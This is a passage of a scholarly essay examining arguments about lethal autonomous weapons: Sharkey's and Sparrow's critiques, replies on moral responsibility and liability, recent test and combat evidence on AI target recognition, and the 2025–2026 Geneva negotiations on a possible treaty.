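Much of Sharkey's 2012 article is about the words used to describe robots. The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names, such as "UNDERSTAND", that programmers give to parts of their programs to describe what they hope the code will do. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. Sharkey applies this to Arkin's "guilt", a number that disables weapons when it gets high enough. People who feel guilty are aware of their obligations and can bear responsibility for what they did. The program has no such awareness, and a name like "weapons disabler" would not imply any. But readers who accept the word "guilt" may go on to accept that a robot can be compassionate, or more "humane" than a soldier.

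He compares the guilt variable to a thermostat in a care home. The owner saves money by turning down the heating, and the elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Requiring the thermostat was a moral decision, but nobody would call the thermostat itself ethical.

Sharkey's argument about wording is good, but it does little damage to Arkin's claim about outcomes. If robots with governors killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that benefit would not depend on what the programmers had called their variables. Sharkey comes close to conceding this in *Killing Made Easy*, where he writes that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints that help reduce civilian casualties. The vocabulary can still do harm, because the term "ethical governor" may lead legislators to believe that the technology already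 works.

### Accountability and the call for a ban

Sharkey worries that if a robot kills the wrong people, there may be so many candidates for blame that it is impossible to tell which of them was at fault. They include the commander who sent the robot, the person who programmed the mission, the manufacturer, and the senior staff or policymakers who decided to deploy it. Each might blame another, or claim that the machine was damaged or that somebody had tampered with it. This worry is more practical than Sparrow's 2007 argument that none of the candidates fairly deserves the blame. It is also hard to tell who was at fault in an air crash, but investigators often can when they have good records.

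Sharkey quotes a reply from the lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who argue that trials after the event are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. He answers that without accountability many more civilians could be in danger. Both sides make predictions about civilian deaths without giving figures.

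Sharkey and Sparrow also founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009, with Jürgen Altmann and Peter Asaro. In its mission statement, they proposed that states discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems. Sharkey's models for a ban were the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China had not signed them, but he thought there had been little substantial use of either weapon since the treaties.

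### Sparrow's concession and the argument from respect

By 2016 Sparrow's position had shifted. He still agreed with Sharkey that robots would be unable to fight lawfully in cities or against insurgents for the foreseeable future, but he granted that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. There are few civilians in submarine warfare, and tanks and warships have distinctive shapes and radar signatures. He wrote that autonomous weapons might even be more reliable than people in settings like these. The main remaining difficulty is recognising enemies who are out of the fight, such as a crew fully occupied with keeping their ship afloat after it has been holed below the waterline.

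He also nearly gave up his 2007 argument as it applied to the weapons then being planned. He now suspected that the argument depended on a richer kind of autonomy than he was assuming, and he thought that at least some of these weapons would have no agency at all.

Sparrow did not accept that robots need only do better than soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for protecting civilians is perfection, and that Arkin's comparison matters only to people who care only about the number of deaths. The soldier has no excuse, but a commander is in a different position because she has to send somebody or something. If she picks the option likely to kill fewer civilians, she is not excusing anyone's negligence, and non-consequentialists can also think she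 chose well.

Sparrow now based his objection on respect for the people the weapons kill. In 2007, this had been only one of his three reasons for requiring that someone answer for the deaths. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war one must relate to an enemy as a person and acknowledge whatever makes him a legitimate target. If the robot does the killing, nobody relates to the victim in this way. But Sparrow recognizes that a robot without moral agency is more like a tool. The relation would then be between the officer and the victim, as it can be when an officer launches a cruise missile at coordinates without knowing who is there.

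He therefore relies on convention instead. What counts as mistreating a corpse depends partly on shared understandings, but mistreating one is still wrong. Similarly, he thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows profound disrespect for human life, and he considers this enough to justify a ban.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply under the same title in the same journal, denies that autonomous weapons differ morally from weapons that people already accept. It adds that if sending soldiers is permissible and robots would cause fewer civilian casualties, then sending robots is consistent with respect. The first point is strong, and Sparrow himself had raised the comparison with cruise missiles. The second is less convincing, because Sparrow was writing about respect for enemy combatants, and an army can spare civilians while treating combatants with contempt.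 A bigger problem for Sparrow is that the convention may depend on what people believe about the machines. If people recoil from killer robots because they expect the robots to shoot the wrong people, better robots could change their minds.

### Heller and the idealised soldier

In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons idealise human soldiers. Schwarz and Renic quote him at length in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). Heller lists overconfidence, stereotyping, confirmation bias and other habits of mind that make it hard for soldiers to comply with the law of war, and he doubts that training can do much about them. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to compliance. He also complains that objections of principle would forbid autonomous weapons even if using them reduced civilian casualties.

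In a symposium on Heller's article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic's case depends on soldiers being good, and that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They cite Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to suggest targets, as an example of a real system. A person still approves each target, but may have to approve as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. This is evidence against rushed human approval at least as much as against autonomy, and Heller himself doesn't think human supervision solves every problem. But Schwarz and Renic are right that soldiers have to be compared with machines as they are.

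Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, also argues in the soldiers' favour that those who break the law of war nearly always understand what it requires of them, an understanding machines had generally lacked. Training and the threat of punishment can therefore influence soldiers' conduct.

### Evidence from tests and from combat

According to Heller, identifying combatants and recognising surrender "involve little more than object recognition". If so, tests of object recognition should help show how well machines could do both. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of publicly available detector on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3%. This score falls when a detector misses things, reports things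 that are not there or outlines them badly, so it does not mean that the model was wrong 70% of the time. On a stricter version of the score, no model reached 10% for small objects seen from the air.

These detectors were trained on civilian images, and the researchers concluded that military systems need military training data, so an army's own system should do better. The test also classed tanks and family cars together as "vehicle" and soldiers and civilians together as "person". It measured whether the models could find people, which a weapon must do before it can tell soldiers from civilians.

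Performance can also vary greatly from place to place. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose image model to classify military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third, a difference they link to video quality. A commander who had tested the model on the first video would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second. Sparrow had wondered whether a robot could tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and newer models still sometimes make this sort of mistake. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) includes an example in which a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

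Later evidence has weakened Sharkey's doubts about machine reasoning much more than his doubts about sensing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 written scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with complications such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. The scenarios require a model to work out how a rule applies to a particular situation, which Sharkey said the governor could not do, and some involve his hard proportionality problem.

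The figure calls for some caution because the three AI models that did the scoring were also among the nine tested, although they followed checklists written by military lawyers. A weapon without a radio link might need a model small enough to run on a laptop. Such models did far worse, complying in 31% to 38.5% of cases and taking about half a minute to decide. When the researchers compressed them to run faster, one model's compliance fell to 7.5%.

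The scenarios are also written, so someone has already picked out the facts that a weapon would have to detect for itself. A model may correctly answer that a surrendering soldier must not be attacked, and still fail to detect his raised hands in a blurred video. High scores on written problems are good evidence of general ability, but they don't establish how a weapon will perform in combat.

There is much less evidence from combat. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This is weak evidence about how an autonomous weapon would compare with a soldier, because Maven leaves the decision to people, and harm can rise when an army carries out more strikes or different ones. But it is a reason not to assume that faster analysis of more data will protect civilians.

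Autonomous weapons have now killed people in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024, killing at least two soldiers. It also reports that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Calculating an error rate from these deaths would require knowing how many attacks there were and who else was nearby. The maker of the Bakhmut drones said that AI identified the targets, but also that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If that is right, the safety of any civilians in the field would have depended on whoever selected it. Sharkey anticipated the legal defence of such attacks in 2009, when he wrote that the law could treat robots confined to a "kill box" like a bombing mission.

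## Who is liable: answers from philosophers, lawyers and states, 2011 to 2026

Whoever selects a kill box controls much of what happens inside it. Sparrow's objection concerns machines that give people less control, so punishing an officer would mean punishing him for a decision he did not make. Philosophers have replied that someone can agree to take the blame, that not every death requires someone to blame, that the machine makes no decisions, and that people could punish the machine itself.

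### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accept most of Sparrow's argument, including his reasons for excusing the programmer and the machine. They also object that Arkin's responsibility advisor does not address this argument, because a robot with restricted choices is no longer the kind that worried Sparrow.

Their solution is a "blank check". Before any robots go to war, a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, publicly agrees to take the blame and praise for whatever the robots do. They compare this person to a ship's captain, whose job includes taking the blame for her officers. They argue that blaming someone who has consented is not scapegoating, and that if nobody consents, the army should not use the robots.

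Consent answers part of the objection, since a general who signs knows what she is risking. But she controls only the decision to launch. Suppose two generals sign the same blank check and launch the same robots in the same conditions, and only one general's robots bomb prisoners. Only that general faces punishment, though both made the same decision. Consent also doesn't usually transfer guilt. No court would let a mother serve her son's sentence for murder, even if she sincerely volunteered. Signing a blank check is therefore a reasonable basis for removing a general from command, but a doubtful one for convicting her of a war crime.

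Signing would at least give the signatory a strong reason to insist on good tests. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the answers might be enough to halt development.

### Tolerable failures

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They blame the people who deploy a robot if it resembles Sparrow's child soldiers, just as they would blame someone who let a learner driver take the car out alone.

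For simpler robots they borrow the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability a system ought to achieve. Suppose an engineer must build a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and the inspector probably is too. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

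For robots, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions of use. If the level allowed one dead non-combatant for every 100 combatants attacked, and everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for that death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may owe it to the few patients harmed by a drug it was right to sell.

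This is the best reply to Sparrow's objection, because it blames people only for things they control. It leaves nobody to blame for some killings, but Sparrow already accepts that about accidents.

Using robots also raises a question of fairness, since an army that sends them protects its own soldiers and may move the risk onto foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but exposes one million people to five times their original risk. The second policy saves more lives but still seems unfair to the million.

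Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions for using robots. Civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. If both conditions are met, foreign civilians also benefit, though less than the soldiers who stay at home.

The first condition is close to Arkin's hypothesis, and nobody has the combat data to show that a particular weapon meets it. It also compares risks only within a single war. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots might make it too easy to start wars, and if there are more wars, civilians may not be safer overall even if they are safer in each one. The comparison would also have to include the risk to surrendering soldiers, which is easy to add in theory.

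### Whether the machine decides anything

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's machine is incoherent, because nothing can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, an autonomous weapon that is a genuine agent bears responsibility and has rights or interests. Otherwise, it is a social institution in physical form, and the problem is the familiar one of how to deal with things many people do together.

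In the surrender case, this suggests that the bombing carried out people's earlier choices, such as a programmer's decision to give weight to frightening the enemy and an official's decision to approve the software. If so, the officer and the programmer cannot say that the machine chose for itself. But perhaps none of these people had enough control to deserve the blame for a massacre, which leaves us again with Sharkey's long list of suspects. Child soldiers seem to make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, so Robillard's two options may not be the only ones.

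The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends blaming the machine. The essay imagines future robots that feel no pain but have "machine guilt". Human criticism would trigger this state, which would make the robot revise how it values its possible actions. One purpose of blame is to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong and change, so a robot that responded to criticism could deserve blame. People could then disable or destroy the robot to express condemnation. They may be readier to blame robots than Sparrow assumes. In one experiment, a robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game, and 65% of them held it accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable.

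Punishing the robot avoids blaming people for things they could not control. But the essay concedes that engineers could build the robot to revise its values as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, which would make the punishment unnecessary. An army might also find it convenient to scrap one aircraft, declare the matter closed and leave the people who approved it in their jobs. The essay accepts Simpson and Müller's approach for current and near-future weapons.

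### The surrender case in court

Suppose that Sparrow's aircraft has bombed the surrendering soldiers in a war between two states. There are three versions of the case:

- **Deliberate misuse.** The officer launched the aircraft knowing that it would bomb soldiers who surrendered, and wanting it to.
- **Known risk.** Tests had shown that the aircraft missed one white flag in twenty. The officer launched it anyway and hoped for the best.
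- **Unforeseeable failure.** The aircraft had passed thorough tests and failed in a way that nobody could have predicted.

| Doctrine | What someone must prove | Deliberate misuse | Known risk | Unforeseeable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct liability for a war crime | The officer intended the killing and knew the facts that made it a crime | Conviction likely | Conviction unlikely | No liability |
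| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | May reach the officer's superiors | Probably none, as no human subordinate committed a crime | None |
| Developer's criminal liability | The developer helped in order to bring about the crime | Only if the developer was in on the plan | Unlikely | None |
| Developer's civil liability | A defect or negligence, and no immunity | Immunity often blocks the claim | Immunity often blocks the claim | Immunity often blocks the claim |
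| State responsibility | The state's forces broke international law | Liable | Liable | Arguably liable |

**Direct liability.** The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists the killing of a surrendered combatant as a war crime. Prosecutors must also prove *mens rea*, the state of mind required for a conviction. Under Article 30, that normally means intent and knowledge, and the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The officer who wanted the prisoners dead clearly meets this test, because he used the aircraft as his weapon. But ICC judges have taken the phrase to mean virtual certainty, and a failure rate of one in twenty falls far short of that. Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is therefore generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC.

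Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is wider in one respect. Article 85 covers certain attacks if the attacker acts "wilfully". In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" included recklessness. But the same article covers attacks on soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, only if the attacker knows that they are. So a reckless officer is easier to convict if the victims are civilians than if they are surrendering soldiers. National law may go further. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

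**Command responsibility** is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander *should have known* about the crimes. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no *mens rea*. The rule therefore does not cover the known-risk case, which its lower standard would otherwise suit. The clearest accountability gap in the existing rules is that a commander who carelessly launches a machine that kills prisoners probably cannot be imprisoned under international law, even though one who carelessly fails to stop soldiers from shooting them can be.

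**Developers.** Under the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is normally liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that sells a flawed targeting system to make money has no such purpose. Civil claims face different obstacles. In the United States, the government is immune from claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the Supreme Court has shielded contractors that build equipment to the government's precise specifications and warn it of known dangers. Relatives of people killed on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system, but an appeals court rejected their claims in 1992.

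**The state.** Under the law of state responsibility, a state is liable for wrongful acts attributable to it, including those of its armed forces, generally without proof that anyone had a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. If a human observer would have seen the white flags, the machine's failure to detect them is a poor excuse, even if nobody could have predicted it. If the aircraft had mistaken civilians for soldiers, the state could more plausibly argue that it had never aimed an attack at civilians.

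Making a state pay is harder than establishing that it is liable. Courts in one country usually cannot hear claims over the wartime acts of another country's forces, and the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner a US warship shot down in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

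### *Mind the Gap* and war torts

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that these obstacles leave victims with almost nobody to hold to account, and called for a ban. They accepted that a court could convict someone who used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. They were concerned with cases like the other two, where the weapon does something nobody intended.

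Other lawyers think existing law is sufficient. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a human always decides how to program the weapon and whether to use it, so someone can still be responsible when no human takes part in a particular attack. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, answered *Mind the Gap* in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing?"

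Schmitt's point is strong for an officer who knows that the weapon cannot comply with the law in the place where he sends it. It is weaker for the officer whose weapon had the one-in-twenty failure rate, because international criminal law may not cover his bad decision. But the same gap exists when people operate the weapons, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not help the victims in those cases. In 2015 an American gunship crew mistakenly attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none of them with a crime, on the ground that the attack was unintentional.

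In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one could be convicted of a war crime. She proposes holding the state that used the weapon liable for serious violations of this kind, which she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation instead of going to prison. Crootof compares her proposal to the development of modern tort law in response to industrial accidents. In a later article, she extended the idea to harm from any weapon, including harm to civilians from lawful attacks.

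War torts suit failures that nobody could have foreseen, because a state can pay compensation even when nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller similarly note that making somebody legally liable for every failure might prevent many unjust deaths, even if nobody was morally at fault. War torts would not satisfy Sparrow's wish to see culprits prosecuted, and a rich army might treat compensation as a running cost. They also require states to agree to pay and to accept a body that can order payment.

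### The Geneva clauses

States have been reluctant to agree even to much less. In their December 2025 draft, members of the GGE on LAWS provisionally accepted that people and states remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". They must also investigate possible violations of the law of war, and should give operators understandable controls, instructions and training. In *Box V* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause about machines.

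These clauses would add little in a case of deliberate misuse, which is already a war crime, though they would rule out the excuse that the machine made the choice. They would help most with known risks. An officer who ignored alarming test results would more clearly breach the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. But the clauses create no new crime, so he would go to prison only if another law made his recklessness criminal. They would do little about an unforeseeable failure. The state might have to investigate, but people answer only for "their decisions", and nobody would have made a bad decision. The draft has no clause on compensating victims.

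The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but criticises its definition. The September text requires only that the weapons and other components operate together, whereas the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". The September text also specifies engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, different components may find, confirm and attack each target, so people may be unable to tell in advance which combination counts as the weapon. That could also make it harder to say whose component failed.

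Delegates also disagreed about how much to require of the technology. The words "predictable" and "traceable" do not appear in the December draft. During the 2026 talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to preserve provisions to ensure that the weapons are "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". Traceability matters for liability because, without good records, investigators may be unable to tell a known fault from one that nobody could have foreseen. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the organisation complained that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

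Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. A year later, more than 70 supported using the group's work as the basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Midway through the review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. ABC News reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

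The conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night. Their proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate" an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group, also blames the United States for weakening the text, though in his account Russia held out at the end.

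On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding, and any one of them can block it.
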